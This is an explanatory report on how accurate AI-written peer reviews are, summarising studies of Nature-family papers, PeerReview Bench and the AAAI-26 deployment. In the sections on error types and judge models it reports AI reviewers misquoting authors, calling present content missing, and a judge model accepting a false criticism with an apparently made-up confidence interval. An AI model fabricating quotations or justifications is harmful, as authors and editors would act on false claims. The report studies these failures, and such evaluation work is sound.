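# Can AI-generated peer reviews be trusted? Coverage, accuracy, and invented or misread claims

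## What a peer review has to get right, and how reviews are tested

In peer review, researchers check each other's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. A few people who know the subject read the manuscript, and each writes a review covering what the paper claims, where it is weak and whether it should be published. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write reviews too. Some authors ask for an AI review before they submit, some conferences add one to the human reviews, and some reviewers have a model write the review they agreed to do.

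Authors use a review to revise their paper or argue back, while an editor, or an area chair at a conference, uses it to judge whether the paper should be accepted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at ICML, a large machine learning conference, where 17,886 reviewers served, 1,728 area chairs weighed their reviews and recommended decisions, and more senior chairs settled which 6,552 of 24,661 submissions to accept. The review form asks for a summary, questions for the authors, an overall score from 1 to 6, and an assessment of the paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality. A false statement in the assessment can cause the authors weeks of needless work, and it can get the paper rejected if the chair accepts it without checking.

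An AI reviewer is a language model that writes a review, alone or with tools and several rounds of prompting. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a simple one in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* Software extracted the text from a paper's PDF and put the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote feedback in a single pass. The average paper from the Nature family of journals had about 12,400 tokens, so the prompt held little more than half of it. The model also could not interpret figures.

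Newer AI reviewers are often agents, models that take a series of actions using software tools. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave their agents the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and any submitted code, along with a command line and web search. They blocked the publisher's site so that no agent could look up the published version or its reviews. In one case, the AI reviewer read the code for a method of simulating molecules and noticed that the code passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking the matrix first. It reported that the solver crashed when the matrix was not invertible. GPT-4 in the 2023 setup never saw any code, so it could not have made that criticism, and error rates from one design do not apply to the other.

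### How a review goes wrong

A hypothetical paper reports a trial of a sleep app with 120 students. Half are randomly assigned to use the app, and the rest carry on as before. After a month, the app group sleeps longer. But the authors left 20 students who stopped using the app out of their analysis, and those may well be the ones it did not help.

A reviewer who doesn't mention the 20 students has missed a real problem. One who complains that the trial has no control group has misread the paper, since the students without the app are the control group. A reviewer who writes that 40 students dropped out, or cites a 2019 trial that doesn't exist, has invented a claim. Misreadings and invented claims are both unsupported claims, which much of the literature calls hallucinations.

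A reviewer can identify a real flaw and still misjudge how serious it is. The students knew whether they had the app, but that was almost unavoidable, so a reviewer who treats it as fatal exaggerates the problem. Mentioning the 20 missing students only after a list of typos makes the opposite mistake. A criticism also has to be specific. "The evaluation could be more thorough" fits almost any paper and is too vague to act on.

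Catching these failures takes different kinds of checking. A careful reader can settle the control group question from the paper alone. Checking the 2019 trial requires a literature search, and judging the complaint about severity requires someone who knows what sleep researchers accept.

### Counting hits and misses

Most studies break a review into criticisms, each a separate point about one aspect of the paper, and count them. Suppose the sleep paper has 10 real problems, and an AI reviewer makes 8 criticisms, of which 6 are true and name 6 different problems. Precision is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are true, here 6 of 8, or 75%. When a judge marks each criticism true or false, this is also the reviewer's correctness rate. Recall is the share of the real problems that the reviewer identifies, here 6 of 10, or 60%. A reviewer can trade precision for recall by making more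 criticisms. Making 40 instead of 8 would probably identify more of the 10 problems, but would also leave the authors with many more false criticisms.

Coverage can mean either the share of a paper's real problems that a review raises, which is the same as recall, or the share of the problems raised by other reviewers. If a human reviewer made 5 criticisms of the sleep paper and 2 of them also appear in the AI review, coverage of the human review is 40%, even if all 5 criticisms were wrong.

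Measuring recall fully requires a complete list of a paper's problems, and nobody has one for real papers. Some researchers therefore plant errors so that they know at least some of the problems. Others rely on judges. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the ways of evaluating reviews into four groups, defined roughly as human-centered (people grade the review), reference-based (researchers compare it with existing human reviews), model-based (a second language model, called a judge model, scores it) and aspect-oriented (researchers score separate qualities one by one). Human graders can be biased, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomized trial in which people who rated reviews gave too much weight to style over substance.

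### Why agreement with human verdicts proves little

An easier test is whether the AI reviewer gives the same score as the human reviewers, or predicts the same accept or reject decision. Many evaluations have used this test, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues object that it ignores the comments the authors receive. Two reviewers may both reject the sleep paper, one over the 20 missing students and the other over a control group it wrongly says is missing. The test would count these two reviews as agreeing.

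Human verdicts are also an unreliable benchmark. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. One committee accepted 43 papers in total, and the other rejected 21 of them.

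The conference had grown more than fivefold by the time its 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, on 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The disagreement falls to 16.0% if papers that a chair had marked as borderline count as agreements. The committees largely disagreed about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with 3 in common.

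Given these numbers, decision-matching looks like a weak test. The 2021 committees agreed with each other on 77% of the papers. A program that rejected every submission without reading it would have agreed with either committee about as often, because each accepted around 23%.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They modeled each score as a sum, y = f + b + e, where f is the quality of the paper as all reviewers see it, b is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and e is that reviewer's own view of that particular paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. They also warn against pursuing consistency alone, because two committees that accepted papers according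 to the number of references would agree with each other but make bad decisions.

Human reviewers disagree over merit, and they may not reliably catch errors either. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team tested this by planting errors in three papers that went to conference reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. In *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's article about a talk by Shah, Makkuni (2025) reports that for the paper with a blatant error, 54 reviewers did not comment on the flawed part, 19 considered it sound, and one wrote that it looked fishy. Makkuni does not account for the other five. GPT-4 caught the blatant error on every run, but it found a less obvious one only after the researchers directed it to the right section.

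The one-in-79 result concerns a single flaw, so it does not measure how often people catch mistakes in general. But reviewers also missed errors in a more recent case. The startup GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found hundreds of AI-invented citations in at least 53 of them, Fortune (2026) reported. Each of those papers had passed three or more reviewers. An AI reviewer that overlooks a false reference or a broken proof is doing no worse than many people, which matters when a study gives an error rate for the AI but none for humans.

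### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 miniature computer science papers, each giving little more than a setting and its main claims, and put one error into each. GPT-4 found the error in 7. The scoring was generous, because the researchers collected three answers to each of three prompts and counted a success if any of the nine was right. GPT-4 also raised false alarms on two of the papers. All six papers where it failed lacked a full proof, so the model had to spot the false claim from outside knowledge. None of the eight other models they tried found any of the errors. In a pilot, specifically asking the model to look for errors worked much better than asking it to write a review, which matters for any test that asks only for a review.

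Liang and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR, a machine learning conference. They asked how much GPT-4's criticisms had in common with those of the human reviewers. Their measure was the number of GPT-4's comments that matched a given human reviewer's, divided by the number of comments GPT-4 had made:

| Papers | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans |
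|---|---|---|
| Nature family | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% |

So GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer about as often as another human did. But these percentages are shares of GPT-4's own comments, not of the points in the human reviews. GPT-4's coverage of the human reviews was lower. In the Nature-family sample, it raised 11.39% of the points made by only one human reviewer and 31.67% of those made by three or more.

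The researchers did not check whether the matching comments were true. GPT-4 also did the matching, with fair accuracy against human annotators (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.4%). To test whether the model's feedback was generic, the researchers paired it with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal, and the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. That is good evidence that the matching comments were specific to their papers, but the test can't show whether the other two-thirds were. In a separate survey of 308 researchers who got feedback on their own work, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, and the main complaint was vagueness.

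Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, came closest to checking the content. Forty researchers in natural language processing (NLP) read reviews sentence by sentence and marked a sentence deficient if it got the paper wrong, gave no constructive feedback, criticized without evidence or was merely emotional. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus wrote 60 of the reviews, covering 20 papers. The researchers marked 13.97% of the sentences in those reviews deficient, compared with 6.27% in 380 human reviews.

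The models misread papers about as often as human reviewers did, although a larger share of their sentences was deficient. Misunderstandings made up 9.87% of the models' deficient sentences and 22.86% of the humans', or about 1.4% of all sentences in both cases. The models' extra deficient sentences came largely from demands outside the paper's scope, such as more experiments or more languages, which accounted for 30.49% of their deficient sentences and only 4.35% of the humans'. The models' low rate of misreading is partly due to generic criticism, which Du and colleagues describe as superficial and mostly applicable to any paper in the field. The models also cited no specific works, so they could not have invented any citations. They were also bad at telling good papers from poor ones. On a ten-point scale, they gave accepted papers 7.43 on average and rejected papers 7.47, while human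 reviewers gave 6.41 and 4.81.

Later models have improved on all of these results. GPT-4's 7 out of 13 came on miniature papers, with nine attempts at each. In November 2025, Xi and colleagues tested models on full-length machine learning papers with errors that undermined a central claim. The best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71.

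## Forty-five scientists grade AI and human criticisms of Nature-family papers

Tests with planted errors don't measure whether an AI reviewer's other criticisms are true, so someone who knows the field has to check them one by one. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to do this for reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and published the results in May 2026. The scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms, some from AI reviewers and some from the journals' own reviewers. They graded both by the same rules, so readers can compare the AI and human error rates.

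Seventy-three of the 82 papers appeared in *Nature Communications*. Thirty-eight are in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. The researchers used a paper only if the journal had released its reviewers' reports, the authors had posted the manuscript they first submitted, and one of the recruited scientists worked in the subfield. With the posted manuscript, the AI reviewers could judge the same text as the human reviewers. All 82 papers eventually passed peer review, so the results may not hold for the weaker manuscripts that journals reject.

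In December 2025 the researchers ran three agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the papers. Each agent could make at most five criticisms, starting with the most important, and had to back each one with quotations from the paper, its code or other literature. In the prompt, the researchers warned the agents that experts would check every claim and told them to leave out minor issues, even if that meant making no criticisms. The agents averaged 4.2 criticisms per paper. The human reviewers, who had no limit, averaged 8.8, and one made 72.

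### How the scientists graded

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism. They first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if they had even a slight doubt. If the point was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or too minor to belong in a review. Unless it was too minor, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

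In the imaginary sleep trial, a complaint that there was no control group would fail the first question, on correctness, while one about a misspelled table heading would be correct but only marginally significant. A complaint about the 20 missing students would get the best grade on all three questions, as long as the reviewer pointed to the passage that mentions them.

Subtracting this study's correctness rate from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The scientists could mark a criticism incorrect because it was based on a misreading of the paper or because it was muddled. They were asked only about each criticism's main point, so one with a false detail in its supporting comments could still count as correct.

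For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently graded the same criticisms, 908 in all. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the criticisms, on significance for 59.9% of those both considered correct, and on evidence for 88.0% of those that reached the last question. Researchers usually adjust such figures for chance agreement, but two common adjustments give very different results for correctness. Cohen's kappa is 0.28, which is conventionally labelled "fair", and Gwet's AC1 is 0.82, or "almost perfect".

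Kappa and AC1 use the same formula, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but they estimate chance agreement differently. The scientists marked about 89% of the criticisms correct. Kappa's estimate is the agreement two graders would reach if they assigned verdicts at random in that proportion, which is 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.80, so the observed agreement of 0.858 is hardly better than chance. AC1 assumes that graders guess only on hard cases, and that there are few hard cases when nearly all the verdicts go one way. Its estimate is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.20.

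Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 and can reasonably say that the scientists mostly agreed, but the low kappa points to a real problem. Both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms and both rejected 36, but they split on the other 129. They therefore agreed on fewer than a quarter of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them considered wrong. An average over hundreds of criticisms can still be informative despite this disagreement, but a single verdict of "not correct" is weak evidence. The scientists agreed more about the AI reviewers' errors (kappa 0.47) than about the human reviewers' (0.12).

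### Less often correct, more often significant

After grading a paper's criticisms, each scientist picked the best and the worst of its human reviews. The table compares these with the AI reviews. Each figure is an average that weights every paper equally. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
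|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, and the differences are statistically significant, though only barely for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.046). The abstract says that all three exceed the lowest-rated human on every dimension, which is too strong for correctness. None of the three differences is significant in the paper-by-paper comparison, and the lowest-rated humans rank above two of the AI reviewers if every criticism counts equally instead of every paper. By that count, 86.0% of the lowest-rated humans' criticisms are correct, compared with 86.9% for GPT-5.2, 84.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.6% for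 Gemini 3.0 Pro. It is safer to say that these AI reviewers made errors about as often as the lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper. A Harvard comparison with paid expert reviewers, however, found fewer incorrect claims from the AI.

At a correctness rate of 86.2%, a review with five criticisms contains about 0.7 wrong ones on average (5 × 0.138). If errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.862⁵, or 48%, so about half of such reviews contain at least one wrong criticism. At Gemini 3.0 Pro's rate, it would be 63%. Errors probably aren't independent, because some papers are harder to review than others. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, differences between papers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in correctness. This clustering leaves the average at 0.7 but concentrates the errors in fewer reviews.

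The AI reviewers offset their errors by raising more important points. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

Percentages favor a short review, though. Across all the grading sheets, 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms passed all three tests, about 5 per review, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's, about 2.4 per review. The human reviews averaged about 0.7 wrong criticisms each, and GPT-5.2's about 0.5. An author with the top-rated human review therefore had about twice as many useful points to work with and only slightly more wrong ones to discard.

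The scientists' opinions of whole reviews fit this better than the percentages do. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, Claude Opus 4.5's on 32.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's on 30.3%. Against the lowest-rated human, the figures were 73.4%, 68.8% and 59.6%.

### What the five-criticism limit and the labels did

Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI. The limit probably made the AI look better on some measures and worse on others. The agents had to rank their criticisms and were told to drop minor ones, whereas a journal's reviewer usually lists everything, including typos and unclear captions, because the authors need to fix those too. Such comments lower the share of a human's criticisms that count as significant without making the review less useful. Comparing the agents with each human's five most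 important points would be fairer.

A later experiment suggests that the AI could have written longer reviews without a loss of quality. When the researchers raised the limit from five criticisms to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4, it made 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6. Its coverage of the good human criticisms rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, and the share of its own criticisms that passed all three tests rose from 93.8% to 95.5%. The limit clearly reduced coverage, but the evidence on quality is weaker because a judge model did the grading, and it graded GPT models much more leniently than the scientists had.

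The graders also knew which reviews were AI-written. The sheets labeled them "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3", and the rigid format of claims and quotations would have identified them even without labels. This could have raised or lowered the AI's grades. Several scientists wrote that they were impressed that an AI had read the code, while another accused an AI reviewer of producing "word salads". The comparison among the three AI reviewers is less exposed to this bias than the comparison with humans, because the labels did not name the model and the order changed from paper to paper. Separately, the evidence test favored the AI because the agents had to support every criticism with a quotation and the human reviewers did not.

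The agents reviewed old manuscripts with access to current literature, which could lower or raise their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a 2022 manuscript on the basis of a 2024 paper, and the scientist marked the criticism incorrect for that reason, despite considering the claims fine. A reviewer of a new submission could not make this mistake, so it lowers the AI's score unfairly. On another paper, a scientist noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 had an advantage because it had cited the later, published version of the paper it was reviewing, even though the researchers had blocked the publisher's sites. The models may also have been trained on some of these papers and their public reviews, which blocking websites cannot prevent.

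### Overlap with human reviewers and between AI reviewers

Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points. A second human reviewer made 25.8% of the criticisms that the first had made. A single AI reviewer covered the first review about as well, making 27.1% of those criticisms with about half as many criticisms of its own.

The result depends on what counts as the same criticism. Kim and colleagues separate a criticism's target, the part of the paper it concerns, from what the reviewer says about it. If one reviewer complains that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another that its colors are hard to tell apart, they share a target but not a criticism. A single AI reviewer addressed 64.2% of a human reviewer's targets, compared with 43.8% for another human. Three AI reviewers together addressed 83.0% of the targets but made only 46.3% of the criticisms, so an author with only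 those three reviews would miss more than half of the human criticisms. Coverage was better for the human criticisms that passed all three tests, at 36.3% for one AI reviewer and 59.2% for three.

These figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgments of which criticisms matched. Comparing every criticism with those in the other reviews of the same paper gave 65,704 pairs, too many for the researchers to check by hand. They first tested the model on 164 pairs they had labeled themselves. It recognized 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1%) and rejected 91 of the 94 others (96.8%).

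A false alarm rate of 3.2% sounds harmless, but it matters when real matches are rare. Suppose that 34 of 1,000 pairs of human criticisms really match. The judge would find about 30 of them, and would also flag about 31 of the other 966 by mistake. It would report roughly 60 matches, and half would be wrong. The researchers therefore applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening that works backwards from the flagged share to the true one:

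true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is 87.1% and specificity is 96.8%. The correction cuts the match rate from 6.0% to 3.4% for pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers. It raises the rate only from 20.7% to 20.9% for pairs from two different AI models, because the false alarms and missed matches nearly cancel out.

AI reviewers repeated each other about six times as often as human reviewers did. The exact ratio is uncertain because the false alarm rate is based on three mistakes, none of the 164 test pairs came from two human reviewers, and the 95% interval for the human rate runs from 0% to 7.7%. The interval for the AI rate is 16.2% to 25.4%, so a real difference seems likely. But part of the difference arises because the AI reviews were about half as long, and shorter reviews produce higher rates. Two identical lists of five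 different criticisms contain 5 matches among 25 pairs, or 20%, while two identical lists of ten contain 10 among 100, or 10%.

The scientists noticed the repetition themselves. On a paper about machine learning models of atomic forces, all three AI reviewers criticized the same comparison, between a model trained on 133 structures and a rival trained on 133,500, though each gave a different explanation of what was wrong with it. The scientist who graded the reviews wrote that together they would miss many substantial points that a human reviewer had raised. Agreement among several AI reviewers is therefore weaker support for a criticism than agreement among several people.

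About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for AI criticisms that a human had also made. The AI-only criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% compared with 63.5%). Overall, 48.1% passed all three tests, about the same as for the top-rated human's criticisms.

### Misjudged severity and overlooked content

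The scientists could add comments to their grades, and 392 of these comments describe a specific strength or weakness of an AI reviewer. Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 types. Because commenting was optional, the counts show what the scientists chose to mention and are not error rates.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer was unfamiliar with the field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from an experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, did not give enough detail about its statistical fit for outsiders to reproduce the result. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on farming and biodiversity for basing global projections on models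 whose main variables explained between 5% and 36% of the variation. The scientist replied that an R² of 0.36 "is impressive!" in ecology.

These comments have their own weakness, because a field's habits are not always good. One scientist dismissed a request for more statistical rigor on the grounds that machine learning researchers no longer care much about it. Another conceded that the criticized practice was, unfortunately, still common in physics. An outsider's objection may be useful in such cases, even if it is no reason to reject the paper. The CERN paper's authors, however, could not reasonably have acted on the request, and an editor who took it seriously would have held them to a standard that nobody else in the field has to meet.

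Another 46 comments were about excessive demands. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that a study of brain disorders relied on gene activity maps from people without those disorders. The scientist considered this accurate but not constructive, because the authors had no realistic way to fix it. A human reviewer would more likely have asked them to mention it as a limitation. For an optical spectroscopy paper, GPT-5.2 asked for a full fitting recipe and scripts that reproduce every fit. The scientist answered that the authors had already shared all their data and averaged repeated measurements, and asked what else they could have done.

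Reviewers who don't know a field's norms or who demand too much are misjudging how serious a problem is, and a correctness rate measures this kind of error poorly. A grader who agrees with the facts in such a criticism can mark it correct, even though it would mislead an editor who doesn't know the field.

Misreading is easier to establish. In 37 comments, scientists objected that an AI reviewer had overlooked something in the paper or called it missing. For example, a paper projecting future air pollution in China used climate models that are known to underestimate fine particles. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the authors had failed to correct for this, but the paper includes an equation and several lines of text on a calibration against measurements from 2012 to 2017. An editor could easily believe this criticism, because it would have been a good one for a paper without that equation.

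Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents' memory. An agent reads many files, and when its record of the work grows too long, it replaces the earlier parts with a summary and may lose details. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and at least some of the apparent misreadings came from the material that the agents received. Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. According to the scientist grading this criticism, the description was there but had no subheading. GPT-5.2 reported that another paper's data files were empty. One scientist found complete files in the download, while a second found that the files in the supplied folder were empty and the full versions were on GitHub.

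Outright invention seems to have been rare. Only five comments were classed as misquoted or fabricated quotations, and not all of them are clear fabrications. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.0 Pro misquoted the authors and then criticized them for the misquotation. The requirement to quote the paper may have reduced such errors. But the scientists did not have to check every quotation or reference, so the true number could be higher.

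The remaining complaints were mostly about usefulness. In twenty-four comments, the scientists called a review vague, long-winded or unclear about what the authors should do. GPT-5.2 opened its review of the MRI paper with six paragraphs on biological effects, although the paper was mainly about engineering.

### Reading the code

The scientists also made 132 comments about strengths. In the largest group, 45 comments, they praised the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and methods, and in another 28 they praised them for reading the submitted code. One scientist said that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

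The most serious problem caught was in a paper on a wireless patch for monitoring health. The authors wrote that its motion sensor took up to 800 readings per second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second pause in the main loop of the submitted code, which limits the patch to about two readings per second. According to a note in the code, the pause was there to avoid clogging the connection. The scientist who graded this criticism concluded that, if the authors had used this code, the core data in the paper were wrong. In a paper on predicting which proteins interact, Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the program added its own predictions for the test cases to the network it was using to predict them. The scientist grading that criticism confirmed this from the code and pointed out another bug.

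In another 27 comments, the scientists credited the AI reviewers with specialist knowledge. The AI reviewers seem to know much of the technical content of these fields but much less about which shortcomings researchers in them accept. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a chemistry paper for claiming to control the three-dimensional arrangement of its products without reporting the proportions of the different forms. A chemist confirmed that this mattered for one of the compounds and that the human reviewers had not mentioned it.

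The scientists did not check all of these catches carefully. One scientist used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to verify three criticisms about code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 about a fourth. Others wrote that they had not examined the code, or had read only part of it. The study's correctness rates are therefore least certain for the criticisms that human reviewers are least likely to make.

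### PeerReview Bench and later models

Repeating 469 hours of grading for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues turned their data on 78 of the 82 papers into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench. Recall is the share of human criticisms that passed all three tests that the AI reviewer also makes. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that a judge model passes on all three tests, which is stricter than the usual requirement that a criticism be true. The table gives results for seven of the 12 models and the scientists' grades for the three they assessed.

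| Model | Precision (judge model) | Passed all three tests (scientists) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | not graded | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | not graded | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 50.2% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | not graded | 26.6% | 41.4% |
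| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | not graded | 13.9% | 22.6% |

Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 roughly tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 gained precision but lost recall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer of the human reviewers' points than Gemini 3.0 Pro had. Recall is low partly because the average paper has ten good human criticisms and an AI reviewer could make only five. An AI reviewer also gets no recall credit for finding a real problem that the human reviewers missed. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 3,900 machine learning papers, starts from a similar objection, that human reviews cover only some of a paper's problems and contain mistakes.

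The precision figures are less trustworthy than the recall figures. On nearly the same papers, the judge model passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists had passed 60.0%. Its pass rate was also 22 points higher than the scientists' for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 3 points higher for Gemini 3.0 Pro. These uneven errors widened GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro from 10 points to more than 35.

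The researchers tested three possible judge models on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had each graded, and each model agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did. But since most criticisms are correct, a judge can score well on that test while accepting many bad ones. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and ten of those 13 were AI-written. One was the false claim that the air pollution paper had not corrected its climate models. GPT-5.4 gave unrelated reasons for accepting it, including an impossible confidence interval that it appears to have made up.

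GPT-5.4 also sometimes erred in the other direction. It rejected the criticism of the wireless patch, which both scientists had accepted, because the submitted code might not be the code the authors had run. This doubt is fair, and the scientist's own comment included the same caveat. Adding more judge models would probably not help much, because the three models agreed with one another about significance far more than they agreed with the scientists (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.55).

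The same researchers offer their agent as a free, open-source service, CMU Paper Reviewer, which gives authors feedback before submission. It tries to address some of the weaknesses the scientists described by suggesting a specific edit for each criticism, letting authors dispute criticisms, and providing an option to ignore literature published after a chosen date. On PeerReview Bench, its precision was 95.5%, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two other public services, Stanford Agentic Reviewer and OpenAIReview, respectively.

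Much of that lead may come from the choice of model. The 95.5% is for GPT-5.4, and the judge model graded GPT-5.4's predecessor especially leniently. OpenAIReview ran on Claude Opus 4.7. With that model and a limit of five criticisms, CMU Paper Reviewer's precision was 71.5%. Its recall was 39.0%, slightly lower than OpenAIReview's 41.0%, although OpenAIReview made almost four times as many criticisms per paper. The Stanford service had the highest recall, 45.4%, with about 11 criticisms per paper.

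## AI reviews on 22,977 submissions to the AAAI-26 conference

In the second half of 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The people deciding on these submissions saw the AI reviews. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, by contrast, scientists graded reviews of manuscripts that journals had already accepted, so a false criticism could no longer harm anyone. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the AAAI-26 system and describe it, along with the survey that followed, in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call it the largest deployment of AI reviews to date.

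AAAI received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people. In the first of two phases, each paper received at least two human reviews and one AI review. A senior committee member read these reviews and recommended whether the paper should continue. Papers that continued received more human reviews, and their authors could reply before the committee made its final decisions. The AI review did not replace a human reviewer, and it gave no score or recommendation.

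Leaving scores out of the AI reviews avoided a likely weakness, which is that AI reviewers are too lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions, though the comparison is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of those submissions.

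Although the AI review gave no score, a false criticism in it could count against a paper. According to AAAI's instructions for reviewers, senior committee members saw the AI review as soon as it was ready. Human reviewers saw it only after the paper was rejected in the first phase or, if the paper survived, once its authors could respond. They could then report errors, and the chairs could regenerate the review or exclude it. This came too late for papers rejected in the first phase, whose authors had no chance to reply, so only the senior committee could have noticed a misreading in time. AAAI kept these access rules for its 2027 conference, for which it planned a revised AI system.

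Authors who reached the second phase had little room to correct mistakes in their reviews. AAAI (2025) allowed them one response of 2,500 characters to all their reviews. It aimed to give each paper five human reviews and one AI review, which left roughly 400 characters, or a few sentences, per review. The AI reviewer did not revise its review after reading the response.

### From PDF to finished review

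GPT-5 wrote the reviews at its high reasoning setting. It was OpenAI's most capable available model at the time, though the company has since released newer ones. In early tests, Biswas and colleagues found that a model given only the PDF misread mathematical notation and table structure. They therefore ran each PDF through olmOCR, a text-recognition program trained on scientific documents, to produce a text version with the equations and tables marked up. GPT-5 received both versions and instructions on when to rely on each.

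It then examined the paper in five stages, and at each stage it could see the results of the earlier ones:

| Stage | What GPT-5 examined | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main contribution | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organization | None |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, data, measures and statistics | Code interpreter |
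| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Code interpreter |
| Significance | Related published work, to judge novelty and find missing comparisons | Web search |

GPT-5 could use the code interpreter to run a calculation instead of guessing its result. It could not check a paper's own code, because the system received only the PDF. The agents that found the half-second pause in the wireless patch's software had the advantage of access to the code.

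GPT-5 next combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. In the self-critique stage, it checked the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, and then revised the draft. In the imaginary sleep trial, the evaluations stage should catch the 20 students missing from the analysis, and the self-critique stage should remove any complaint that the trial had no control group.
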